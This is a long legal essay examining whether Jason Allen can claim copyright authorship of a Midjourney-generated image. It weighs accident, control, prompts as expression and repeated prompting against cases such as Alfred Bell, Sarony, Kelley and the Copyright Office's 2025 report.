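The U.S. Copyright Office called the thunder passage dictum in its brief of January 2026, citing a New York court that had done so in 1995. A year before that brief, the Office had written in its own report that the court in *Alfred Bell* "held" that an author may adopt an accidental variation. The brief's description is better, but that may not help the government much, because a judge in Colorado doesn't have to follow Frank's holding either and is free to find both parts of the opinion persuasive.

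The government's more important reply is that Frank was writing about accidents in a person's own expression. It reads him to mean that such expression is original to that person, whether "inadvertent or deliberate." On this reading, nobody can become the author of another's expression by formally adopting it. The government says that whether authors must intend what they make is not at issue in Allen's case. It objects that all or nearly all of the expression came from random noise and a machine-learning model. It says Allen could not adopt that expression as his own, just as a person could not adopt someone else's work by approving it or natural beauty by cultivating it.

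This fits the mezzotints well, but Allen would not be taking another person's expression, since the law does not recognize Midjourney as an author. The government also doesn't explain what makes an accidental mark someone's own. Elsewhere in the brief, it says that an author must "conceive and execute the expressive elements of a work". Taken literally, that standard would exclude the startled engraver's scratch, because he did not conceive it, yet the government seems willing to let him keep it.

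The government also uses *Alfred Bell* against Allen's edits. It argues that Allen gained no rights in the Midjourney image by retouching it, just as someone who engraves an old painting gains no rights in the painting. That is a sound answer to the suggestion that his work in Photoshop gave him rights in the whole image. It doesn't answer the adoption argument, because the painting already had an author before it was engraved, and the dispute here is over whether the Midjourney image had one.

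### Other accidents

Suppose thunder startles an engraver, and his tool leaves a bright streak across the sitter's cheek. In the trial print the streak looks like lamplight, and he keeps it. Allen would say the engraver adopted the streak, and the government would say it was the engraver's own expression. The example doesn't show which side is right, because every fact in it favors the engraver. His hand made the streak, he had scraped the rest of the plate on purpose, and he could have reworked the cheek if he had disliked it.

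Thrown paint is a better test, since so much of the result is unplanned. Plutarch's painter, who got by luck an effect he wanted but could not produce, is less help to prompters than he first seems, because he threw the sponge himself and had already painted the horse. Jackson Pollock is harder to dismiss in this way, because he dripped and flung paint over whole canvases. He could not have said where every drop would land, yet hardly anyone doubts that he was the author of his paintings.

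The Copyright Office explained in its report that Pollock chose the colors, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and used his own body movements to carry out those choices. In the Office's view, authorship depends on how much control a person has, not on whether they can predict the outcome. This seems right about Pollock, and it also means that Allen's opponents can't win just by showing that his pictures surprised him.

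Dan Burk, a law professor, goes further in *Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, by Jackson Pollock*. He assigns authorship to whoever used the AI system, as he would with a paintbrush or a saxophone, and thinks that such systems only seem autonomous. If he is right, the prompter is in the same position as Pollock. The comparison is fair in one respect, since neither a brush nor a model can be an author. But when Pollock swung his arm differently, he could see why the paint landed somewhere else. A prompter may also learn what changing a word does, but most details of the picture don't correspond to any word in the prompt.

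Photographers depend on luck too, and Allen relied on *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013). Donald Harney, a freelance photographer, had photographed a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a Boston church. The father later became notorious as an impostor who called himself Clark Rockefeller, and Sony restaged the photograph for a television film. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for Sony because it had copied little beyond things Harney had not created, such as the pair's pose and clothes. Courthouse News reported that the opinion listed timing, along with lighting, angle and focus, among the elements of a news photograph that copyright can protect.

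Allen quoted the opinion's tenth footnote to show that chance does not prevent copyright. The government replied that, according to the same footnote, Harney had not caught a rare moment by luck. The court therefore didn't decide how luck affects a photographer's copyright, so the footnote gives little support to either side.

The rest of *Harney* is more useful. Someone who happens to photograph a heron swallowing a snake has a copyright in the photograph but doesn't own the event it shows, so another photographer can photograph another heron doing the same thing. Allen wants more than that, since he claims the figures themselves. He could fairly answer that the heron is a fact, whereas his opera singers never existed outside the image. But this shows only that the singers are the kind of thing copyright can protect, and he still has to show that they came from him.

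In a footnote to his motion, Allen conceded that choosing a shell on a beach "may not make one the owner of that individual shell." "Owner" is the wrong word, because someone who picks up a shell may well own it. But the finder doesn't get a copyright in the shell's shape, because the finder discovered the shape and did nothing to produce it. *The Random Muse*, an article about artists who work by chance, raises the possibility that they too discover their works, in the sense in which *Feist* distinguishes discovering a fact from creating something. Allen's concession probably does little harm to his case, however, because the shell would have had the same shape if nobody had found it, while his picture would not have existed without him.

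*Kelley v. Chicago Park District* is more damaging to a prompter's claim of authorship. Chapman Kelley, a painter, planted a large bed of wildflowers in a Chicago park in 1984, and sued after the park authorities cut it back. The garden would not have existed without him, but he had no copyright in it because its form came from nature. The Copyright Office thinks that choosing among AI outputs resembles tending a living garden more than splattering paint.

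*Kelley* is an imperfect match for prompting because the court also found that a living garden isn't fixed, whereas a saved image is. But the court's reasoning about authorship doesn't depend on fixation. Under that reasoning, a person can start a process on purpose, influence it, like the result and still not be its author.

### Whose act, or how much accident

One obvious way to explain these cases is to ask how much of the whole was accidental. That test would allow the streak on the cheek and exclude the shell. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) leans this way on AI, arguing that if the system's expressive contribution is substantial and the human mainly wrote prompts or chose among options, the human part may be too small for authorship. *The Random Muse* notes that chance plays some part in many ordinary works but dominates only in rare, strange ones. But it is hard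 to say how much of a Pollock is accidental, and if most of it is, the test wrongly excludes it.

The other way is to ask whose act caused the feature. This works for the shell and for Pollock, but "caused" has to mean more than "would not exist without". Kelley's flowers would not have been there without him, but he chose only where they stood, not the shapes of their petals. The test should be whether the particular feature got its form from something the person did. A splash gets its form from the throw, even when the painter could not have predicted it. Allen's prompts may explain why his singers wear helmets, but the noise and the model determined whatever his words left open. As the government points out, he never claimed to have specified how many people there would be, which dresses they would wear or where the light sources would go.

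This version does not easily fit the example that started the discussion. A flinch at a clap of thunder is hardly an act, and the thunder and the engraver's nerves may have shaped the streak as much as anything he decided. If he can claim the streak, the reason must lie partly in the rest of the plate. He was making an engraving, the accident happened within it, and he chose to leave the streak there when he could have removed it. If he had instead left a blank copper plate out in a hailstorm and liked the dents, Frank's sentence, read by itself, would let him adopt those too, but the dents would not be a variation in anything he had made.

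So the amount of accident matters, at least when the accident doesn't get its form from what the person did. An author can adopt a stray mark as part of a work that is otherwise the author's own, but it is much harder to see how someone can adopt an entire picture, unless the prompts had already supplied enough of its expression to form a work that the rest could become part of.

Allen made some changes by hand. If his hand had slipped while retouching the picture in Photoshop and left a streak of light that he decided to keep, *Alfred Bell* would support a claim to the streak, provided it was more than trivial, but not to the AI-generated singers underneath.

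## Whether a prompt is an idea, an instruction or an expression

*Alfred Bell* helps a prompter only if the prompt has already supplied a good part of the picture's expression. Some organizations that wrote to the Copyright Office said prompts never do this, because they are only ideas, or only instructions for something else to carry out. Others said a detailed enough prompt is expression.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the prompt with the output. Copyright may protect a prompt as a literary work, but whether its writer is also the author of the resulting picture is a separate question.

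### A sonnet as a prompt

Shelley's "Ozymandias" describes a ruined statue in a desert. Two huge stone legs stand without a body, and a broken face, frowning and sneering, lies half buried in the sand nearby. Suppose a living poet had written the sonnet this morning and pasted it into an image generator. The poet would have a copyright in the poem, and a magazine that printed it without permission would normally infringe the copyright.

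The generator might well return a picture of two stone legs and a face in the sand. But the sonnet doesn't specify how far apart the legs stand, which way the face points or where the sun is, so a second run would probably produce a different statue that fitted the poem just as well. The poet wrote every word of the prompt, but the shapes that differ between the two statues did not come from the poem. If a human illustrator had drawn the scene, the illustrator would be the author of the drawing. The poet might be able to stop its sale as an unauthorized adaptation, but that right would come from copyright in the poem and would not make the poet the author of the drawing.

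The same words can therefore be expression in one work and only an idea for another. "A shattered visage lies" is one of many ways to describe a broken face on the ground, so as poetry it is expression. As guidance for a picture, it conveys the idea of a broken face, which could be drawn in countless ways. The software company Adobe told the Copyright Office that a prompt is not copyrightable "because the prompt represents the idea". That is a fair point about the picture, but not a general rule about the prompt's text.

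Behr, Nimonaj and colleagues (2025) write in *Copyrightability of AI Prompts*, a committee report for the International Trademark Association, that American lawyers generally regard prompts as unprotected because they are short and functional. Under a rule called merger, nobody can have a copyright in a wording that is the only likely way to express an idea. The prompt "Celadon owl pitcher" is probably an example, since there are few other ways to ask for one.

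None of these obstacles applies to every prompt. In *Oracle v. Google* (2014), a federal appeals court said that whether a short phrase can have a copyright depends on whether it is creative. The law protects computer programs as literary works even though they exist to instruct machines. In *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), the Supreme Court allowed copyright in the designs on cheerleading uniforms even though the uniforms have a practical use. Behr and colleagues reason from that case that a haiku or limerick could have a copyright even if someone used it as a prompt. They call this a stretch, and apparently no court has ruled on it. Their caution seems unnecessary for a poem that already has a copyright, since using it as a prompt can't take the copyright away, but it makes more sense for text that somebody writes only to get a picture.

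A copyright in the prompt would usually be little help against someone who copied the output. A person who copies the picture of the statue, for example, copies none of the poet's words. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* calls such a copyright "thin" because it would cover only the content and sequence of the prompts. The Kernochan Center, a copyright research center at Columbia Law School, warned the Copyright Office against extending it further. Since one prompt can produce endless different pictures, a right over all of them would come close to a copyright in a method of making pictures, and the Copyright Act excludes methods.

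The case is different if the prompt's words reappear in the output. If a poet gives a language model a sonnet she wrote and asks it to improve the poem, and it changes two lines, the other twelve are still hers. Similarly, a drawing given to an image model may remain visible in the result.

### What the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025

The Office concludes in its report that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone give users too little control over the output to make them its authors. It accepts that a highly detailed prompt could contain the expressive elements a user wants, but says the prompt still doesn't control how the system turns those elements into an output.

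The Office illustrated this by asking Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe", followed by a long string of terms about weather, lighting and picture quality. Gemini returned a cat with glasses and a pipe but without the "highly detailed wood" the prompt requested. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, coloring or pose, or ask for the human hand that held the newspaper. When the Office ran the prompt again, it got a very different cat.

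Some systems also rewrite prompts before using them. ChatGPT, for example, expanded users' requests into longer prompts for the image generator DALL-E 3. In the Office's view, this further weakens the user's claim to authorship.

The cat example is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it is one prompt on one system and much of the prompt consists of stock phrases such as "cinematic lighting" and "8k". It shows that this prompt left most of the picture open, but not that every prompt must. An association of intellectual property owners objected that someone who asks Midjourney for a city under water "is going to get a city scape under water". That is true, but it shows only that the user controls the subject, which the Office doesn't deny.

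The conclusion applies only to prompts alone. A person may have a copyright in their own material that remains perceptible in the output, or in creative changes and arrangements they make afterwards. The U.S. Copyright Office said in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright can protect an output where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements", and that merely providing prompts is not enough. The conclusion also doesn't affect someone who asks a model for ideas or an outline and then writes the work themselves.

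The conclusion also applies only to the technology of its time. The report says that AI systems might someday give users so much control that the system's contribution becomes "rote or mechanical", but that more automatic rewriting of prompts could instead reduce users' control. The editing models that the government's brief sets aside appeared within months.

The U.S. Copyright Office says that whether a human contributed enough must be decided case by case. This is in slight tension with its general finding about prompts. If the facts of each case matter, someone with an exceptionally precise prompt should have the chance to show that the prompt determined the output. The National Law Review points out that the Office doesn't have the final say after *Loper Bright*, so courts may give applicants that chance even if the Office disagrees.

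### The sculptor, the programmers, the builder and the map printer

The Office based its conclusion largely on older cases in which one person had an idea and another carried it out. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a charity conceived a sculpture of a homeless family and asked an artist, James Earl Reid, to make it. Reid sketched the design and made the sculpture, and the Supreme Court treated him as an author. But the main dispute was whether Reid was the charity's employee, which would have made the charity the legal author. The Court's sentence about translating an idea into expression stated a general rule before the Court turned to the exception for employees. The Court also left open whether the charity might be a joint author, so the case supports the Office less directly than its frequent quotation suggests.

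*S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989) is closer to prompting. A woman who worked for Payday told a team of programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. She wrote none of the code and knew no programming language. The appeals court held that a customer does not become a joint author by telling the author what a commissioned work "should do or look like".

In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a contractor a small sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. Another appeals court held that the builder was not an author of the drawings either, because he had conveyed only ideas. The precedent is unfavorable to prompters, since the builder had supplied a sketch and not just a description.

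*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) reached the opposite result. Andrien collected a set of maps and had a printing firm combine them. The printer brought them to the same scale, relettered the street names and marked diving sites and other places of interest. But Andrien had directed the work "in specific detail", and the printer had not changed the substance of what he wanted. The appeals court held that he could be the author. It compared him to poets and novelists, who keep their copyrights when someone else runs the press. It added that the other person's part must be "rote or mechanical transcription".

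Under these cases, a person can be the author of something that other people physically made, as long as the instructions already contained the expression. This depends on how much the instructions left for others to decide. Andrien left his printer very little to decide, while Payday's employee left all of the code to the programmers.

*Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kaiser, Song and Frankel, 2025) cites three other cases that are more favorable to people who direct a work. In one, the court held that a man who directed a camera crew at the wreck of the *Titanic* was the sole author of the footage. In another, the court refused to make a worker in the glass artist Dale Chihuly's studio a joint author, because the worker had been following Chihuly's directions.

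The third, *Gaiman v. McFarlane* (2004), is the most useful to prompters. A writer described comic-book characters, and an artist drew distinctive figures from the descriptions. The appeals court held that the characters were a joint work, although the writer's contribution "may not have been copyrightable by itself". If describing a character can make someone a co-author of the drawn figure, a verbal description is not always a mere idea. But the court made the writer a joint author with the artist, not the sole author of the drawings. A joint work needs at least two authors who intend to combine their contributions, and a model can't be one of them.

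### Where a generative model fits

A model's place on this scale depends on what someone asks it to do. A novelist who asks a language model to correct the spelling in a chapter uses it much as Andrien used his printer. Someone who specifies the position, size and color of every shape in a poster, and has a language model write the code that draws it, is also close to Andrien. With most prompts, the model's role is much closer to that of Payday's employee. In one of the Office's examples, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user leaves the rhyme scheme, the structure and the words in each line to the model, and these are nearly everything that copyright would protect in a poem.

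It is harder to give complete instructions when the prompt and the output are in different media. A chapter submitted for correction already contains the words of the corrected chapter, while no description contains the lines of a drawing. The Kernochan Center told the Office that a text would need "an extremely high degree of precision" before its writer could claim the picture. Such precision is possible in principle, since a musical score uses marks on paper to fix a melody note by note. But the phrase "a melancholy waltz" doesn't fix a melody, and prompts are usually more like that phrase than like a score.

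Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, took a more generous view, telling the Office that a person who gives enough detail for the output to reflect "that person's original conception" should count as its author. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, and the law professor Daniel Gervais also thought this could happen, though rarely. The Office itself expects that technology could one day make it possible. Much of the dispute is therefore about how precisely present systems follow detailed prompts, which can't be settled from the cases about builders and printers.

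Prompters can also object that in all of these cases another person had worked on the thing in dispute. Payday's opponent was the company that had written the program, and judges have good reason to protect the main author of a work from claims by everyone who made a suggestion. A model has no such claim, so perhaps a court could be less strict with the person who prompts it. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the main reason the courts gave. The court in *S.O.S.* said that the supplier of an idea is no more an author of a program than "the supplier of the disk" on which it is stored, and that would be just as true if nobody else had a claim.

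The Office thinks prompters are in a weaker position than people who commission artists, because a client can oversee and understand what an artist is doing. For example, a client can look at a half-finished portrait and ask the painter why the hand is so large, while the user of an image generator can see the result but usually can't find out why the hand came out that way.

### Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde

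Allen prefers to compare Midjourney to a camera, which also can't be an author. The leading case on photographs is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), about Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. The company that copied it argued that photographs have no author because a machine makes them. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted. The Court did not decide whether an ordinary photograph, made with less care, would also qualify.

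The government argues that nothing in Allen's account of his prompts is equivalent to what Sarony did. That slightly overstates the difference, because Allen says he asked for women in Victorian dresses and space helmets on a grand stage, which sounds like choosing costumes and a setting. But Sarony chose a particular costume, and its folds and buttons appear in the photograph because they were in the studio. The phrase "Victorian dress" fits thousands of dresses, and Allen's prompts did not specify one.

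Sarony must also have used words to pose Wilde and evoke an expression. He presumably told him to lean forward or look thoughtful, and Wilde had to interpret this, so giving instructions is compatible with authorship. But Sarony could see the pose before he took the picture and could ask Wilde to move one hand while everything else stayed where it was, which a user who has to generate a whole new picture can't do.

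Allen cited a law review article by Christine Haight Farley, who claims that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. If so, the founding case on photography may have treated someone as an author for directing others. The government correctly replies that the Court did not consider any such assistants. *Sarony* still establishes which choices count, even if the Court was wrong about who made them.

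*Mannion v. Coors Brewing* (2005), a dispute over a photograph of a basketball player, sorts these choices into three kinds. A photograph can be original in its rendition (including angle, lighting and exposure), in its timing, or in the creation of its subject. Timing matters little for a generated picture, which doesn't capture a passing moment. Allen's best argument is that he created the subject, because no opera singers were standing in front of him. But a photographer creates a subject by arranging people and things for the camera to record, while a prompt describes a subject and leaves the system to produce its appearance. *Mannion* also says that protection comes from "the features of the work itself", so a claimant has to identify the choices in the picture.

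### Snapshots made with hardly any choice

Courts now protect photographs that involved far less thought than Sarony's. Kaiser and colleagues describe a dentist who took before-and-after pictures of a patient's teeth in about five minutes. A trial judge found no creativity in them, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2019, crediting the dentist with choosing a camera, taking the pictures close up, and having the patient smile and look at the lens. In *Cruz v. Cox Media Group* (2020), a man out walking with his girlfriend photographed an arrest with his iPhone, and the court found creativity partly in his timing. In *Otto v. Hearst* (2018), a wedding guest quickly photographed Donald Trump, who had turned up unexpectedly, and the defendant didn't dispute that the picture was original.

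Kaiser and colleagues imagine Sarony's session ending with Sarony, tired, sitting down in the armchair while Wilde walks over to the camera and presses the shutter without thinking. Sarony had arranged the room, the light and the camera, yet they think a modern court would almost certainly give Wilde the copyright. If pressing the shutter is enough to make Wilde the author, it seems odd that writing several hundred carefully chosen words in a prompt is not enough.

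Kaiser and colleagues conclude that courts should be stricter with photographers, rather than that the Office should be more generous to prompters. Their test is whether a choice foreseeably results in an expressive element of the picture. A photographer who waits for days to catch a fish jumping would pass, because the picture is a foreseeable result of the waiting, but someone who happens to press the button at the right moment would fail, as would a person whose single prompt happens to produce a beautiful image. Kaiser and colleagues would also make photographers state their creative choices at the start of a lawsuit, much as patent owners have to specify what they say someone has infringed.

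This proposal applies the same test to every technology, which is its strength. But Learned Hand wrote in 1921 that no photograph, "however simple", escapes the personal influence of its author, and Kaiser and colleagues themselves call the rulings against photographs anomalies. A judge deciding a prompter's case now has to deal with the existing lenient decisions. Foreseeability is also a doubtful test. It might exclude many of Pollock's splashes, and it might even help some prompters, since a person who keeps generating until the right picture appears somewhat resembles the photographer waiting for the fish.

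The objection can also be answered without changing photography law. The man who photographed the arrest made few choices, but they determined what he could claim. He set the viewpoint by where he stood and the moment by when he pressed the button, and like the photographer of the heron, he had no rights in the event itself. Courts often keep such copyrights narrow. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2003), a photographer of a blue vodka bottle could not stop another photographer from taking a very similar picture. A prompter who wants the copyright in a whole invented scene is asking for much more. This answer is incomplete, because it is hard to see what the dentist's choice of camera contributed to the pictures of the teeth. Some snapshots probably do get more protection than the theory justifies, but that is a weak reason to extend the mistake to prompts.

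### How much control an author needs

In *Prompting Progress* (2024), the law professor Edward Lee argues that authorship does not require control. He was responding to the Copyright Office's 2023 registration guidance, which he describes as requiring authors to have sufficient control, avoid random elements, predict the finished work and dictate its specific results. He finds none of these requirements in the Constitution, the Copyright Act or the Supreme Court's decisions. In his view, the only test is whether a person contributed a minimal degree of creativity "in the origination of the work". Many prompted works would pass this test, but a work that a system produced entirely on its own would not.

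Part of Lee's criticism no longer applies, because the Office's 2025 report says that predictability is not the issue and the government's brief says that randomness does not in itself bar registration. The control requirement remains, and it has better support than Lee allows. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a court has to decide whether the claimant supplied anything more than an idea. One way to do that is to ask who determined the expression.

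Lee also notes that the Constitution mentions "Authors" and "Inventors" in the same clause. Inventors don't have to predict their results or avoid lucky accidents, so he thinks it strange to demand this of authors. The comparison is of limited help, because patents can protect a new way of doing something, however an inventor builds it. An inventor may therefore meet the law's requirements with an idea alone, which an author cannot do.

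His best argument is about selection. Under *Feist*, a person can have a copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of things that nobody owns, such as facts. Someone who writes a prompt combining opera singers, space helmets, Victorian dresses and a great round window has selected unprotected elements, and a viewer can see that combination in the picture. A selection of four elements is probably still an idea, but it begins to look like expression when there are forty, including where each thing stands and what it is doing.

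This seems to be the most promising route for a prompter, but it wouldn't protect the whole picture. *Feist* limits protection to what the claimant contributed, so the prompter would have rights in the combination but not in the singers' faces or the folds of their dresses. The prompter would also have to show that the system had followed the forty instructions. Choosing a favorite from the results adds little, at least according to the Kernochan Center, which says that "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act".

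*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* argues that a generative model breaks the causal chain between what a person intends and the final expression. It contrasts a word processor, which carries out definite commands, with a model, which draws its output from a range of probabilities. It also points out that no painter lets the brush finish the painting by statistical inference. The paper concedes, quoting the law professor Mark Lemley, that finding the right prompt may sometimes be "an art form in itself", but it concludes that outputs belong to everyone unless somebody can justify taking them out of the public domain.

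The comparison with the brush is a good reply to people who call a model just another tool, but the claim that probability breaks the causal chain between prompt and output goes too far. A prompt does influence the output, and changing it usually changes the result. Chance also doesn't settle who the author is. Pollock's paint fell partly by chance, and he was still the author. A user who fixes the seed removes most of the chance but still hasn't chosen the faces in the picture. The argument works better if it treats the prompt as one cause of the picture among several. In most cases the prompt determines what the picture shows, but not the particular lines and shapes that copyright would protect.

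## Whether repeated prompting adds up to authorship

People who care about the result rarely stop at one prompt, and Allen says he entered at least 624. Whether the repetition supports his claim to authorship depends on what he was repeating, since "iteration" can mean at least three different activities.

The simplest form of repeated prompting is to run the same prompt again, with nothing carried over from the previous run. The user learns how much the pictures vary, but has no more influence on the next one than on the last.

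A user can also rewrite the prompt and start afresh, which is mostly what Allen describes. The new prompt may keep much of the old text and draw on what the user has learned about which words work. But the model doesn't use the earlier pictures, and it starts from different noise unless the user fixes the seed.

The user can instead give the model an existing picture and ask for a change to part of it. That picture is an input to the next computation, so the user can keep the parts they like from one version to the next. Midjourney's "variations" feature, which Allen used towards the end, falls between the two methods, because the user picks a picture to vary but doesn't specify what should change.

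### Rolling the dice and loading them

The Copyright Office's 2025 report compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice. The Office says each new attempt gives the user more outputs to choose from without "altering the degree of control over the process" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*).

The comparison to rolling dice fits someone who runs the same prompt again and again. It fits rewriting less well, because a new wording can change the odds for each picture. Suppose a prompt produces a singer in a space helmet in one picture out of a hundred. A user who runs it 25 times, at four pictures a run, has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one helmet (1 − 0.99^100). If the user instead finds a wording that produces a helmet in half the pictures, a single run gives about a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.5^4).

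The Office could answer that better wording only changes the odds. It makes a helmet more likely, but it doesn't determine the curve of the glass or what the glass reflects. That seems right for most prompts. It also means the number of attempts isn't really the issue, since a person who specified everything in one very precise prompt would have a better claim to authorship than a person who wrote 624 vague ones.

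### Allen's mental image

Allen's complaint describes how he reworded his prompts. If an element was missing, he emphasized it in the next prompt. He noted what each word did and how its position mattered, and says he developed a "writing technique" for getting the system to include everything.

He builds on this in his motion for summary judgment, where he argues, according to IPWatchdog, that more than 600 prompts aimed at one mental conception show both creative decisions and intention. In September 2025, Edward Lee, the law professor who thinks authorship doesn't require control, filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting the motion, as Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* notes.

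The complaint also contains a better argument than the number of prompts. Allen says that if different training data had led Midjourney to produce different pictures, he would have kept revising until he got what he wanted. Similarly, a helmsman who keeps correcting for the wind reaches the same harbor whatever the wind does, so the destination is the helmsman's choice. If so, randomness in each run matters much less than the Office supposes, because Allen's corrections would cancel it out.

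But corrections can cancel only the differences the person is trying to correct. If Allen had started over with different noise, he would presumably have ended up with women in Victorian dresses, helmets, a stage and a round window, but nothing he has said suggests that they would have been the same women in the same poses.

Allen's own account supports the same conclusion. The complaint describes the scene he had in mind as women in helmets performing opera for an audience, and elsewhere as women "with orbs for heads" staring through a portal. Both descriptions may well fit the same picture, but they also fit many others. The complaint says that Allen was "somewhat satisfied" with the last set of images, finished three, and applied to register the one he liked best. It doesn't explain how the three differed, but if all of them realized his conception, the conception can't have determined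 which picture he got.

### Effort, intention and process

The Office's first reply to the 624 prompts is that the "time, expense, or effort" spent on revising prompts is irrelevant, as quoted in Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law*. This follows from *Feist*, and Allen doesn't really dispute it. He says in the complaint that the prompts point "not purely to effort, but to intentionality."

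Allen can fairly draw that distinction, since a person can work hard without any plan. But wanting something specific isn't the same as making it. In its court brief, the U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions, and looks at several attempts before accepting one. Even if the collector had a clear picture in mind from the beginning and was very hard to please, the artist is still the author of the painting.

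Both sides are a little inconsistent about whether the process matters. Allen complains that the Office looked into how he worked, and cites the Office's own rule that examiners should ignore the time and effort behind a work, yet his main evidence is how he worked. The government quotes Gorsuch's remark in *Meshwerks* that judges look "only at the final product, not the process", but defends a refusal based on how the picture was made.

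How a work was made is irrelevant to whether it is creative enough, which one can judge by looking at it, but it is relevant to who made it. Allen's 624 prompts are therefore relevant evidence if they show that features of the picture came from him, and not just that he was patient.

### The photographer's discarded frames

The government also replies that the repetition counts against Allen, because he would not have needed hundreds of attempts if he had controlled the expression. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that people who prompt a system like Midjourney "must keep trying until it produces an image they deem 'acceptable.'"

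Needing many attempts doesn't, as a general rule, show that a person lacked control over the result. A novelist may rewrite a sentence thirty times and control every word of every version. Allen points out that a photographer may take hundreds of pictures and keep only one, and nobody thinks the discarded frames make the photographer less of an author. Someone who needs many attempts may have a lot of control and high standards, or very little control and average standards.

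The comparison with photography raises a problem for Allen, however. The photographer is also the author of the frames she discarded, because she pointed the camera for those too, so discarding frames isn't what makes her an author. For the comparison to work, Allen would have to be the author of the pictures he rejected, including the early ones that left out things he had asked for. If he wasn't, his claim to the picture he kept must depend on something the rejected ones lacked, such as a much better prompt.

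The Office made a similar point in response to a comparison between prompting and taking a photograph in which someone unexpectedly steps into the frame. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office answered that the photographer is still mainly responsible for carrying out the idea and determining the expressive elements.

Allen also compares his prompting to directing a film. He says in the complaint that the record for takes of a scene with dialogue is 148, and asks the reader to imagine a director doing 624. He adds that the director would probably conclude that the cameraman was incompetent or refused to understand, and would replace him. This is a strange point for Allen to make, because it illustrates the government's theory well. The man who directed the filming of the *Titanic* wreck was the author of footage that other people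 shot, but a director can claim authorship that way only if the crew does what he asks, and Allen's cameraman gets it wrong 623 times.

A series of Allen's consecutive prompts and their pictures could show which description is closer to the truth, and even a few dozen might be enough. If his later prompts each changed one phrase, and each time the feature he meant to change did change while most of the picture stayed roughly the same, that would be good evidence of control. If the pictures instead varied widely from one run to the next, and the right combination happened to turn up in the 624th, the process would look much more like a lottery.

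The court can't make this comparison because Allen withheld the prompts. The government's brief cites appeals court decisions that require a judge to presume an agency acted validly unless the challenger proves otherwise.

### Rabbits, a hologram and Midjourney's advice

The U.S. Copyright Office relies on other people's prompts, including two from its file on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova with images from Midjourney.

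Given the prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy", Midjourney returned four pictures. The government notes that the rabbit, angle, distance, pose, floor, lighting and rainbow were different in each. Several of the rabbits had upright ears, at least one looked unhappy, and one was missing an ear.

Another, longer prompt asked for an elderly white woman named Raya, with curly hair, who was a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship. The picture showed a generic science-fiction setting, which the government says was not the inside of an actual Star Trek ship, and the woman was not elderly. The background included a large viewscreen, and the system supplied its design and whatever appeared on it.

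These examples show two different problems, which the government tends to treat as one. The output may lack something the prompt requested, like the low ears or Raya's age, or the system may have to fill in details the prompt didn't specify, like the rabbit's pose. The twelve owl pitchers from Midjourney's documentation show only the second problem, since all twelve were green ceramic owls, as requested.

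This difference affects how long the evidence will remain useful. A better model may give every rabbit low ears, which would eliminate that part of the government's case. But even a model that follows instructions perfectly will determine the rabbit's pose unless the prompt specifies it.

Midjourney advised users of its 2022 tool to "[c]oncentrate on the main concepts", write short, simple sentences and avoid long lists, and warned that very long prompts weren't always better. A user who specified more therefore risked having more of the prompt ignored. This advice is probably the government's best evidence about the tool, because it comes from the company that made it, which had no reason to play down what it could do.

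Allen's complaint cites guides that advise users, for example, to be specific about elements, colors and composition. According to one, Midjourney responds very differently to "a cat sitting on a sunny windowsill" and "a sunny windowsill with a cat sitting on it". Allen offers this as evidence that prompting takes skill, which it no doubt does. But the two phrases describe the same scene. If swapping them changes the picture a lot, some of the prompt's influence has nothing to do with what the words mean, and a user can hardly claim to have expressed the resulting difference.

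This is still limited evidence. The examples come from a handful of prompts, none of them Allen's, and each shows the result of a single prompt rather than a series of revisions, so they can't show how much a determined user could achieve by the 600th attempt. A proper measurement would run a large set of detailed prompts many times each, then check how many of the requested features appeared and how much the rest of the picture varied, but the brief cites no such study.

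The government may not need it. If the degree of control is a question of fact, as the government says, the Office needs only evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". A few clear examples and the manufacturer's instructions would probably meet that standard for the 2022 version of Midjourney, but they would be much weaker support for a rule about image models in general.

### One picture out of 2,496

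Even if Allen's prompts gave him no claim to authorship, he still looked through a very large number of pictures and picked one, and it is natural to think that so much choosing gives him some claim.

A short calculation suggests how much choice was involved, though it is an illustration and not a legal test. At four pictures a run, 624 runs give 2,496 pictures. If all are equally likely to be chosen, picking one takes log₂ 2,496, or about 11.3, yes-or-no decisions (bits). A person who could repeatedly divide the pile in half and keep one half would have a single picture left after eleven or twelve decisions.

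Looking at more pictures adds little information, because each further bit requires twice as many pictures. To reach 20 bits, Allen would have needed about a million pictures, or roughly 262,000 prompts. At his own estimate of eleven minutes per prompt, that would take five and a half years of nonstop work. A one-megabyte image file contains about eight million bits, although many record fine texture that no one would consider anyone's expression.

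The most important thing the calculation leaves out is the wording of the prompts. Picking one word from a thousand equally plausible ones takes about ten bits, nearly as much as the whole choice among the pictures. A fifty-word prompt could easily contain a couple of hundred bits, even allowing for how predictable English is. Those bits support Allen's claim only if they affected the picture, and "low ears" mostly did not. Still, his wording, which he refused to disclose, could shape the picture far more than his choice among the results could.

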